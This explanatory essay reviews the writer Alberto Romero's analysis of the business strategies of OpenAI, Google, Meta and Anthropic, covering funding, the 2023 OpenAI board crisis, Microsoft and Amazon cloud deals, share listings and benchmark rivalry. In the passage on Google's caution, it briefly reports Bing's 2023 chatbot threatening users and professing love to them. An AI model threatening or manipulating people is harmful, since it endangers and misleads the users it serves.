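# Alberto Romero on the strategies of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic

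## Who Romero is and how he analyses AI companies

Alberto Romero is a Spanish writer on artificial intelligence and the author of The Algorithmic Bridge, a subscription newsletter for readers outside the field. He started it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of it concerns the business choices of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. He asks what each company sells, where its money comes from and which is most likely to succeed, and he bases his answers mostly on public material.

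Romero spent three years as a machine-learning engineer and then about a year and a half as a writer, with work in Forbes.com, OneZero and Towards Data Science, according to the notes to a podcast interview, Data Stand-UP!'s *Alberto Romero · Cambrian-AI Research // Bedrock @ LAPIPA_Studios* (2022). KDnuggets' profile *Alberto Romero* also lists him as an analyst at CambrianAI, where he specialised in large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. On the About page of The Algorithmic Bridge, he calls himself "a writer who once tried to be an engineer". In its launch post, he explained that his friends and family knew little or nothing about AI and that he wanted to change that.

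Romero funds his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, through paid subscriptions and takes no advertising, sponsorship or partnerships. He brought 700 subscribers with him from the blogging platform Medium and, according to a later post, reached a total of almost 18,000, of whom a little over 800 paid. At the $100 a year he lists on the About page, 800 readers would bring in about $80,000 before fees. Free subscribers get an essay every few days. Paying subscribers also get how-to guides, the longer essays, the archive and a weekly news review. *Weekly Top Picks #44* (2023) is a typical review, with ten one-line items in front of the paywall and the commentary behind it.

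No AI company pays Romero, which counts in his favour in this field, but he does have to sell each paid essay with a headline and a few free paragraphs. Of the twelve posts he published between 9 July and 4 September 2026, "The Actual Reason Why Google 'Fell Out' of the AI Race Changes Everything" got the most likes, with 432, about three times as many as the runner-up. The subject or the quality of the essay may explain this, but a result like that can still influence how a writer chooses headlines.

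### The companies and their money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Co-founder Elon Musk tried to take it over in 2018, failed, left the board and stopped funding it, according to Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*. Sam Altman, by then in charge, needed a lot of money for computing power, so in 2019 he turned OpenAI into a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and kept the nonprofit in control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and $2 billion more in 2021, according to Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026). ChatGPT then gained a million users in five days, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023.

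Besides money, Microsoft had distribution, the ability to put a product before users or business customers through channels a company already controls. Its cloud business, Azure, sold access to OpenAI's models. VKTR's *OpenAI is a lot more vulnerable than you think* noted in November 2023 that the number of customers for that service had grown from 11,000 to 18,000 in a single quarter that year. Romero calls Microsoft and Google incumbents, meaning established companies whose existing business can pay for their AI work. Google earns most of its money from advertising, above all in search, and sells AI under the name Gemini.

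Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also depends on advertising for its income. In July 2023 it released its language model Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, used the popular term "open source" for the release. "Open weights" is more exact, because Meta let anyone download and run the model's trained parameters, which a company can do without publishing the data or code that produced them.

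Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which sells a model called Claude and has done especially well with businesses and programmers. Anthropic too depends on larger companies. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) estimates that Big Tech supplied two-thirds of the money AI start-ups raised in 2023, and includes Anthropic among the many firms backed by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon or Microsoft.

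All this spending makes more sense given that several of the companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI defines AGI more commercially, as AI that outperforms humans at "economically valuable work". The definition also mattered in its contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its rights to that system once OpenAI's board declared AGI (Fortune, 2024). Some people in the industry expect the final progress towards AGI to be fast because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. If they are right, a small early lead could grow into a very large one, and a company might rationally spend far beyond its income to get it.

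OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. In 2025 the company dropped its profit cap. The Daily Brief (2026), an anonymous news site and therefore a weak source, reports that in April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive position and OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud provider.

By then Anthropic was growing very fast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) cites the company's prospectus for revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. AI companies and the people who write about them often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. That quarter gives a run rate of $46 billion, but Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), which uses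 the same prospectus. When a business is growing this quickly, its run rate is far higher than the revenue it has earned.

Rijo also found at least $269 billion in commitments to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all resell Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026), Google was also among the large investors lined up for the stock market listing. Google is therefore Anthropic's competitor, supplier, reseller and part-owner at once, which is a reason to be careful with any account of this industry in which one company simply beats another.

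Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it first proposed. The listing and a private placement alongside it raised about $119.5 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI has not yet listed. Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of the company's revenue now comes from business customers and that it expects to be ready to list in 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because demand fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

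### Five forces against OpenAI

In September 2023, when OpenAI was the most talked-about AI company, Romero began a series on how it might fall. In the opening essay, *OpenAI Is the Undisputed King of AI* (2023), he called it the face of the industry, though he granted that it was neither the largest nor the richest company in the field. He then named five forces that could bring it down: "a remarkable success", "the weight of the law", "an awakened giant", "the power of the world" and "a misaligned ally".

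Romero was only partly careful about how much his list claimed. He wrote that the series was "not a prediction of OpenAI's downfall", only an exploration of what could cause it, but a few lines later he described the five forces as already "threatening OpenAI's survival". A list of possible causes is almost impossible to get wrong, since a cause stays possible however well the company does. Saying that the forces were already a threat is a claim about the autumn of 2023, and it needs evidence that OpenAI was in danger then.

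The first instalment, *ChatGPT's Remarkable Success Raised the Bar Too High for Everyone* (2023), presents success as a burden. Romero compares OpenAI to Atlas, holding up a weight that grows with every success. As evidence of that success, he cites $13 billion from Microsoft, projected revenue of $1 billion over the next twelve months and 200 million daily users. The Microsoft figure matches the three investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023. The user figure looks far too high, because two months later Altman told OpenAI's developer conference that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users.

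The main legal issue at the time was copyright. In *Weekly Top Picks #42* (2023), three days after the series began, Romero noted that OpenAI had started to fight the lawsuits against it, that it planned to win them all and that the authors would not give up. Authors were still suing later that month, when George R.R. Martin, Jodi Picoult, John Grisham and other novelists brought a class action. *George R.R. Martin, Jodi Picoult and other top authors take on OpenAI* (Meyer, 2023) described it as another major case among a growing number.

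The awakened giant is Google, which Romero portrays as having slept through OpenAI's rise. The introduction gives only titles for the last two forces, the misaligned ally and "the power of the world". Microsoft is the obvious candidate for the misaligned ally, and in July 2025 Romero wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that OpenAI had "antagonized the one industry incumbent that sponsors its expensive ambitions". What he meant by "the power of the world" is unclear from the title.

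Other people were drawing up similar lists. VKTR's, published two months later, included cheaper specialised models and closeness to Microsoft. It argued that relying on one company for money and computers might keep OpenAI off the Amazon and Google clouds, while Anthropic worked with several large companies. Readers can check that claim against later events, and if The Daily Brief is right about the new terms of 2026, OpenAI did eventually find the arrangement too restrictive. Romero's forces are broader and harder to test. He gives them no weights or probabilities in the introduction, and doesn't say which would have to combine before the company was in real trouble.

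He returned to the exercise in November 2025 with *You Have No Idea How Screwed OpenAI Is*, again in five parts. He kept the heading on Google and added four others: Anthropic's lead among business customers, Altman's candour, Altman's dislike of hard questions, and doing too many things at once. He dropped copyright and no longer gave Microsoft its own heading. The tone also changed, and he was frank about having a stake in the outcome: "I only want to be able to say: 'I told you.'"

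### From evidence to headline

That 2025 essay is also the fullest example of his method, which is to collect different kinds of signs and look for one explanation for them all. To argue that OpenAI is in trouble, he cites Google's quarterly revenue, user counts for both chatbots, a market survey, a loss inferred from Microsoft's earnings report, sworn testimony by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, hostile remarks from former staff and a testy moment on a podcast.

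The breadth of Romero's evidence is a strength. If one item is wrong, the others may still hold, and few readers would have thought to compare the earnings report with the deposition. But the items vary a lot in quality. Romero sets Gemini's 650 million *monthly* users beside ChatGPT's 800 million *weekly* users and calls them rivals. This makes Google look stronger than it is, because a monthly count includes people who used Gemini only once that month. The market survey, which puts Anthropic at 32 per cent of business use and OpenAI at 25, comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

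Public statements are even harder to interpret. In July 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Romero cited the forum and two open letters on AI risk as "arrows of evidence", and concluded in *There's No AI Race* (2023) that the four companies had always been on the same team. Eight weeks later he published *How Google Plans to Crush OpenAI Before 2023 Ends* (2023). The two essays don't strictly contradict each other, because companies can lobby together and still compete for customers. But since the evidence fits both accounts, it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

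The main evidence in the Google essay is staff departures. All eight researchers who wrote the paper introducing the transformer, the design underneath today's language models, had left Google, and Romero writes that "pretty much all" of them left to create or join the competition. He names six. Of the other two, Jakob Uszkoreit had gone into RNA medicine and Illia Polosukhin into blockchain, so the pattern is slightly less tidy, though still striking. Romero offers four explanations for why Google lost them and fell behind, each beginning with "perhaps": it was a good place to train before leaving, it was a slow bureaucracy, it had missed a change in the rules, or it had seen the change and judged the risk to its search business too great. Although the headline is a forecast with a deadline, he presents these explanations as hypotheses and calls the essay's opening "partly-satire, partly-not".

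In December 2023, readers challenged Romero over his coverage of Google's new model, Gemini. He had called it "The Best AI Model in the World" in a headline that also put it ahead of GPT-4, and then it emerged that Google had heavily edited its demonstration video. In *Why Nothing Is a 'ChatGPT Killer'*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, he argued that his critics had confused his claim, that Gemini Ultra's benchmark results suggested it was now the best AI system, with a prediction he had never made, that Gemini would kill ChatGPT. He added that people who write "ChatGPT killer" use the phrase to attract attention, not to make a prediction.

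The distinction is sound, and Romero was right that Gemini would not kill ChatGPT. He dismisses the killer talk because beating GPT-4 on one language benchmark, with "a rather convoluted prompt setting", means nothing in the real world. Google's technical report supports his point about the prompting. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 per cent to GPT-4's 87.3 when each model could draw on 32 reasoned attempts at every question. With five worked examples and a single attempt, the more usual test, GPT-4 led by 86.4 to 83.7. But if the result means nothing in the real world, it hardly supports his headline's claim of "the best AI model in the world" either. The careful version of the claim included the words "benchmark results suggest", which the headline omitted.

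*Google Is About to Overtake OpenAI* (2024) appeared seven weeks later and had better evidence. Google's chatbot had reached second place, level with GPT-4, on a public leaderboard that ranks models by how people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The headline was again a forecast, but this one gave no date. Since it still placed Google behind OpenAI in January, it also implied that September's forecast of Google crushing OpenAI by New Year had been wrong.

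When events overtake an essay, Romero adds a note and leaves the original text visible, so readers can see what he believed and when. On 19 November 2023, when Altman had been dismissed but was rumoured to be returning, Romero published *The OpenAI Drama Confirms an Open Secret* (2023). He later inserted a note saying that Altman was not coming back and would join Microsoft. He published *Three Interesting Predictions on How the OpenAI Crisis Will Impact the Future* (2023) the next day, and soon added a note saying that Altman was back as chief executive.

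His satire has to be read differently. In 2026 he published *OpenAI's Dead*, an obituary for a company that investors still valued at more than a trillion dollars, and promised "Only facts" at the top. The death is a joke, but the entries below it are factual claims that a reader can check one at a time. The first is Anthropic's refusal in February to give the US Department of Defense unrestricted use of its models.

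## OpenAI: the founding promise, the need for money and the tie to Microsoft

The ten entries of *OpenAI's Dead* mix three complaints that Romero has made about the company since 2023: that it is hypocritical, depends on a patron, and tries to do too much for a business losing so much money. They are easier to judge separately because each could be true without the others. For example, a well-focused company can still depend on another company for its computers.

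### The founding promise

Romero set out the charge of hypocrisy in *How OpenAI Fooled Us All* (2023), an essay for The Algorithmic Bridge about the secrecy around GPT-4. He begins with a spoof announcement from the future, in which OpenAI has built AGI, refuses to say how it works and asks everyone to have faith. He tells the reader straight afterwards that he made it up. The argument underneath is serious, and its steps are roughly these:

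1. OpenAI introduced itself in 2015 as a nonprofit that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".
2. That promise was unheard of, and it was the main reason OpenAI attracted so many early supporters.
3. By 2023 the company had become closed, commercial and close to a large corporation.
4. Companies may change, even beyond recognition, and nobody would dispute a private company's decision to put its survival first.
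5. Yet in February 2023 Altman still described the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

Romero concludes that OpenAI behaves as if it still had "the moral high ground" after giving up what had earned it.

He accepts the change itself, so his argument is narrower than the title suggests. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's aim, and doing without investors was a means to it, so OpenAI could in principle take investors' money and still honestly hold that aim. But in 2015 OpenAI wrote that being "free from financial obligations" would let it "better focus on a positive human impact". If that was true, taking on financial obligations would hinder the mission, and OpenAI needed to explain how it would limit the harm.

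Romero's best evidence is the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The safety reason fits the founding mission, since a laboratory that wants to benefit everyone might keep dangerous methods secret. But competition is the kind of pressure OpenAI had said it was free of. Sutskever, then chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the main reason for the secrecy. He also defended it on safety grounds, saying that OpenAI had been wrong about open source and that releasing powerful models openly was "just not wise".

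OpenAI's reply is that its mission needs a great deal of capital. In a fair account of this reasoning from November 2023, Romero wrote that the founders believed AGI would take many billions of dollars' worth of computing power and engineers, so they created a capped-profit company under a nonprofit board. The board would serve "humanity, not OpenAI investors", could dismiss the chief executive, and would decide when the company had reached AGI. The argument is reasonable, since a laboratory too poor to train the best models would have little influence over how anyone used them. But the arrangement only works if the board can overrule the company's funders, and the board's one serious attempt to use its power failed within a week.

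### What the board crisis showed about Microsoft

Romero recorded the events as they happened. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and Greg Brockman resigned as chairman. On Saturday employees and investors tried to get both men back, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, leading the negotiations. The board refused on Sunday and appointed Emmett Shear, formerly of Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday Nadella offered Altman and Brockman a research division inside Microsoft, and about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. The number of signatories later rose to 715. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Altman soon returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

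Romero concluded that AGI "will always be subjected to the interests of the people who pay for it". The events support that only in part. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote, but it could employ the entire staff by the end of the week, which made their threat to leave credible. Romero wrote in 2025 that the staff had signed for fear of losing their unvested shares, not out of devotion to Altman. If he is right, money did defeat the board, but much of it was money the employees themselves stood to lose.

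Better evidence of dependence came from the UK's competition regulator. *AI Partnerships Beyond Control*, Groza's Stanford Law School article, recounts how the regulator spent over a year examining whether the partnership amounted to a merger and decided in 2025 that it did not. But during the investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy since 2019. By then the tie was already loosening. Microsoft had agreed to let OpenAI use Oracle's computers as an exception to its exclusive position, and in July 2024 it gave up a non-voting observer's seat on the board. From January 2025 it kept only a right of first refusal when OpenAI wanted new capacity.

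Altman was also looking for other large partners, and in 2024 he reached a deal with Apple. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *The OpenAI-Apple Deal Is a Hint of Something Bigger... For Microsoft*, Romero asked whether Nadella should worry. He thought not, because Microsoft was getting something "much better", but he kept the explanation for paying subscribers. The free part quotes a report by The Information that Altman and Nadella had discussed the servers Microsoft would need to handle Apple's use of OpenAI, so a deal with Microsoft's old rival would also have meant more work for Microsoft's cloud.

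A year later, in *OpenAI Is in Trouble (For Real This Time)*, Romero (2025) wrote that Apple "likely feels betrayed" because Altman was now working on devices with Jony Ive, the iPhone's designer. OpenAI's relations with Microsoft were also worsening at the time, and Meta was hiring away some of its researchers. Romero argues that the employees who disagreed most strongly with Altman had already left, because they could start their own companies or were willing to give up the money. Those who stayed either agreed with him or found it hard to resist him. Romero thinks OpenAI had once done great work because its people could argue with each other, including about safety, and that without such arguments it faced a slow descent into "innovative irrelevance", even if it stayed rich.

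The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Romero relies on a post that one research scientist quickly deleted and on the testimony of former employees, who are the people most likely to have disliked working there. He concedes that about ten departures from a staff of more than 3,000 is not many, and that OpenAI had come out of some trouble stronger in each of the previous six years. His later essay, *The Actual Reason Why Google "Fell Out" of the AI Race* (2026), quotes an OpenAI employee who would "likely press that magic button" if it could bring about a worldwide slowdown in AI. That public statement suggests that not everyone who stayed is a yes-man.

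### Amazon or Azure

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that would make its cloud business, AWS, the only outside cloud provider for Frontier. Frontier was OpenAI's new platform for companies that want AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Microsoft objected because its contract still required all access to OpenAI's stateless models, which keep no memory between sessions, to go through Azure. Frontier was stateful, so whether OpenAI was breaking the contract depended largely on that distinction. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company would sue over a breach.

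In *OpenAI's Dead*, written the following month, Romero argued that OpenAI was trapped because it needed both Amazon's distribution, to compete with Anthropic for business customers, and Azure credits, to keep funding its infrastructure. He called the two needs "mutually exclusive" apart from "a thin semantic lifeline", presumably the difference between stateless and stateful.

On 27 April, the two companies changed the contract he was describing. OpenAI (2026), in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, though Azure would remain its primary cloud and would normally get new products first. Microsoft published the same terms. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, pointed out that OpenAI already had agreements with AWS and Google Cloud. Microsoft was therefore partly approving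 something that had already begun.

In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's progress. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts those payments at 20 per cent of revenue and interprets the wording about progress as ending the "AGI clause" on Microsoft's rights.

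Romero's claim that the two needs excluded each other was wrong within about a month, and OpenAI has since used both companies on a very large scale. Amazon had paid the whole $50 billion by the end of July and held a stake of roughly 5 per cent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. On 1 December OpenAI (2026), in *OpenAI and AWS expand partnership at re:Invent*, said that its models had grown faster than any other provider's on Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies rent models. It gave no figures, but the statement confirms that its models are on sale there. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September, about 11 per cent of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

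His underlying point about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft holds up better, though Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too, which Romero said much less about. Lu (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, takes the figures from Microsoft's filings and announcements. OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and at the end of June it owed Microsoft $6 billion. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in its financial year to June, perhaps 70 per cent of all its AI revenue. The percentage is rough, because Lu had to estimate Microsoft's total AI revenue from a run rate, and the $24.1 billion combines charges for services with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. Even so, a supplier that relies this heavily on one customer would be foolish to ruin it in court.

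### Losses, free users and business customers

Romero criticises OpenAI for spending 2025 announcing a video generator, a web browser, a device and shopping features when it was already short of computing power. In his five-part essay of November 2025, he called this over-diversification a cause of the other four problems on his list. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), similarly sums up the strategy as "everything, all at once, yesterday", but he explains it differently. He argues that Altman is trying to turn a temporary lead into something more durable, because about half a dozen organisations make roughly equivalent models and OpenAI has no technology that others can't match. If Evans is right, cutting the extra projects would save computing power but wouldn't give OpenAI a lasting advantage.

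The obituary's financial figures are alarming, though they measure different things. Romero gives a projected loss of $14 billion for 2026 and says that OpenAI expects to burn $111 billion more cash through 2030 than it had forecast. The cost of running its models for users quadrupled in 2025, and gross margin, the part of revenue left after such direct costs, fell from 40 to 33 per cent. In *You Have No Idea How Screwed OpenAI Is*, he had given a loss of $12 billion in a single quarter. That figure is an estimate based on Microsoft's earnings report, which has to include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. Dividing that share by Microsoft's stake gives the total loss. A $12 billion loss in three months of 2025 is hard to reconcile with $14 billion for the whole of 2026, unless losses were about to fall steeply. It is more likely that the quarterly figure includes accounting charges that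 used no cash.

An economist at the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that OpenAI could run out of cash by mid-2027. That may still prove right, but Amazon's investment alone is more than three times the loss Romero gives for 2026. OpenAI's long-term spending commitments are harder to explain. On a podcast in 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could promise to spend $1.4 trillion. Altman said revenue was well above $13 billion, offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares, and only then said he expected steep growth.

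Romero writes that 95 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million users pay nothing. His earlier essay gives about 40 million subscribers among 800 million weekly users, which is the same proportion. Evans also says 5 per cent of users pay, and adds that 80 per cent sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. He thinks this light use is itself a serious problem, because a better model may not help someone who can't think of anything to ask ChatGPT this week.

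OpenAI is using advertising to try to earn money from these people. Altman once called it "a last resort", and Romero says the company had no other option. But in 2025 Romero argued that subscription revenue has a ceiling, and that Google and Meta make so much more because advertisers pay them. By that reasoning, a company with hundreds of millions of free users should sell advertisements, even if it does so out of desperation. Evans adds that OpenAI may also want advertising to pay for giving free users the most expensive models, in the hope that they will use them more.

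The market-share figures also appear in *OpenAI Won the Consumer Mindshare* (2026), a comic dialogue in which Romero consults Claude and Gemini about OpenAI as "the most neutral sources" he could find. His Claude character predicts that OpenAI will die before it goes public, but this is a joke about a chatbot discussing its maker's competitor, not Romero's own forecast. The figures are real and come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

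| Share of the business market | 2023 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Anthropic | – | 32% | 40% |
| OpenAI, coding only | – | 21% | 21% |
| Anthropic, coding only | – | 42% | 54% |

Romero writes that OpenAI "has fallen to 27%", which is true if one starts in 2023. But its share hardly moved between the two later surveys, and Anthropic's gains seem to have come mainly from companies other than OpenAI. His most worrying figure for OpenAI is that in early 2026 Anthropic received 73 per cent of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, up from half ten weeks earlier.

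### Checking the obituary

Near the end of *OpenAI's Dead*, Romero writes that the company is dead "like a marriage is dead", and that it will go on making deals, reach a billion users and perhaps even list its shares successfully. This makes the title's claim nearly impossible to test, since a thriving OpenAI would fit it too. His individual claims are much easier to check. He wrote that a share listing required a stable partnership with Microsoft, a settled legal position with Musk, a coherent plan for business customers and a market willing to treat the losses as temporary, and he scored OpenAI "0/4".

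The Microsoft condition was largely met in April. Musk's lawsuit had looked dangerous, because he claimed that OpenAI had misled him as a donor, and a judge had cited Brockman's private doubts from 2017 about the commitment to the nonprofit. In May a jury rejected the claim, by then worth $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk lost again four weeks later, when a judge dismissed a trade secret suit brought by xAI, his AI company (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). Romero had said that OpenAI might win in court and still suffer lasting damage to its reputation. The verdict doesn't answer his moral complaint of 2023, which never depended on OpenAI having broken the law.

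Barmann (2026), in *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing. In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying that, with "everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment". He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying that the company must be able to make decisions against its shareholders' interests. If safety was the reason for the delay, that counts modestly against the charge of hypocrisy. But the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and a top consideration then was SpaceX's listing, after which SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Until OpenAI lists, nobody can say whether stock market investors will treat its losses as temporary.

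Romero changed his mind about OpenAI's focus. In March 2026 OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had cancelled the company's "side quests" to concentrate on business customers, and Romero asked whether a company close to AGI would change direction so completely in the middle of a crisis. By July he was quoting his own description of the same events to support the opposite view. He wrote that OpenAI had "fixed its main weakness" and was roughly level with Anthropic on revenue, reach and ambition. He now saw the cuts as a long-term investment in the race to recursive self-improvement. He had good reason to revise his view, since new facts had emerged, including 10 million users for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. But the change suggests that in March he had read too much into a reorganisation that was only weeks old.

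OpenAI's latest model also counts against the "innovative irrelevance" he predicted in 2025. In July 2026 a headline in The Algorithmic Bridge presented the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 as the point where GPT-5.6 failed. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on it, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found the two roughly tied on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch's staff also graded the models by hand on tasks from their own jobs, which is closer to what a business customer pays for. Astra averaged 65 per cent on those tasks, 17 points behind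 Fable.

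## Google: holding the advantages and choosing whether to use them

Google already owned most of what OpenAI had to get from partners, especially computers, cash and a direct route to billions of users. Romero has rarely doubted that Google could build a leading AI product. Since 2023 he has tried to explain why it so often didn't, and his explanations mix what Google couldn't do with what it chose not to do. The difference matters for forecasting because a chief executive can reverse a decision in a week, while a slow bureaucracy may take years to change.

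### The response to ChatGPT

Romero (2023) writes in *Google DeepMind’s Response to ChatGPT Could Be the Most Important AI Breakthrough* that Google had everything it needed to launch its own ChatGPT first, and more of it than OpenAI. *How Google Plans to Crush OpenAI Before 2023 Ends* lists the chances Google missed. OpenAI released GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, while Google kept its language models, LaMDA and PaLM, and its image generators, Parti and Imagen, as research projects that the public couldn't use.

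One of the four explanations Romero offered in 2023 was slow bureaucracy, which would mean that Google had lost the ability to respond. He mentions bad incentives for promotion, no budget for risk and endless obstacles to releasing anything that might bring bad press. Another was that Google chose not to respond in order to protect search. By April 2025 he had settled on protecting search, and wrote that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was afraid of harming it and "chose prudence over boldness". Mark Pesce goes further in *And Then There Were Two*, an August 2026 opinion piece in The Watershed. He writes, without citing anyone, that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had a working chatbot a year before ChatGPT and that Google wouldn't let DeepMind release it for fear of disrupting search.

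Some of Google's caution was sensible. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and within days the chatbot was threatening users and professing love to them. Microsoft then limited people to five exchanges per conversation. Romero called this approach "ship-then-fix". He concluded in *What You May Have Missed #18* (2023) that nobody can offer hundreds of millions of people a search chatbot that lies and threatens them. Google had far more search users to lose than Microsoft.

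Google was already moving by then. According to a CNBC report relayed by Romero (2023) in *What You May Have Missed #17*, Pichai had told investors that Google would release LaMDA with search features "very soon". Google also merged its two rival research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind and started work on Gemini. Romero hoped that Gemini would combine the GPT family's command of language with the methods behind DeepMind's Alpha systems, such as the Go player AlphaGo. Google did hit back within the year, though without crushing OpenAI. Romero kept Google's plan for paying subscribers, so the free part of the essay gives little of the forecast beyond the title.

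### Winning on every front

By the spring of 2025, Romero thought Google would make no more mistakes. *Google Is Winning on Every AI Front*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge that April, begins with the company's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fast and cheap, and it ranked first on the public voting leaderboard and on several tests of science and mathematics. The testers Romero trusted agreed with the scores. He also cites a chart on which Google "owns the Pareto frontier" for performance and cost, meaning no competitor offered a model that was both better and cheaper.

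He then turns to the rest of the company:

- **Products.** Seven Google products, including Search, YouTube, Android and Gmail, each had at least two billion monthly users. ChatGPT had 500 million a week.
- **Cloud.** Google rented computers to other companies, Anthropic among them, while OpenAI depended on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon.
- **Chips.** Google designed its own AI processors, called TPUs, and had just announced the seventh generation, so it needed Nvidia less than others did.
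- **Phones.** Gemini was already on Google's Pixel 9.

Romero concludes in the subtitle that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a chance, but in the last paragraph he says only that he has made his bet on "who's most likely to win". He also recalls predicting in December 2024 that Google would come out on top by the end of 2025, and says it already has.

For a time, that prediction held for the models. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, ranked first of 147 models on an index that combines many benchmarks, with 153 points to 151 for an OpenAI model from October, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Romero called it much better than the alternatives in *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, but added that benchmark scores are "mostly noise", which is odd given how much he had relied on them in April. OpenAI declared an internal emergency. Nine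 months later, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google's strongest model on sale, Gemini 3.6 Flash, trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on another index.

The premises about Google's business held up better. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) reported in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users. By August 2026 it had more than 950 million, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Cloud revenue was growing at 82 per cent. The premise about price is more doubtful, because the Chinese company DeepSeek was by then selling a model roughly comparable to Gemini 3.6 Flash for about three cents per benchmark task.

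But those advantages only show that Google can afford to compete for a long time, not that anyone else must lose. Some of the advantages also help its competitors. Pesce writes that more than a fifth of Google's TPU production until the end of 2027 is going to Anthropic, which would mean that Google's chips are helping to train the models that beat Gemini.

Romero also wrote very little about coding, which turned out to be the most important area of competition. It appears in the essay mainly as a benchmark score, and the agents he praises do research or operate a computer. In November 2025 there was already a hint that Google was weaker in professional work. Epoch AI's page ranks Gemini 3 Pro first overall but behind an Anthropic model from September on two tests based on such work, GDPval (40 per cent to 43) and the Remote Labor Index (1 per cent to 2). The gaps are small, but businesses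 were starting to pay Anthropic for this kind of work.

### What Hacker News objected to

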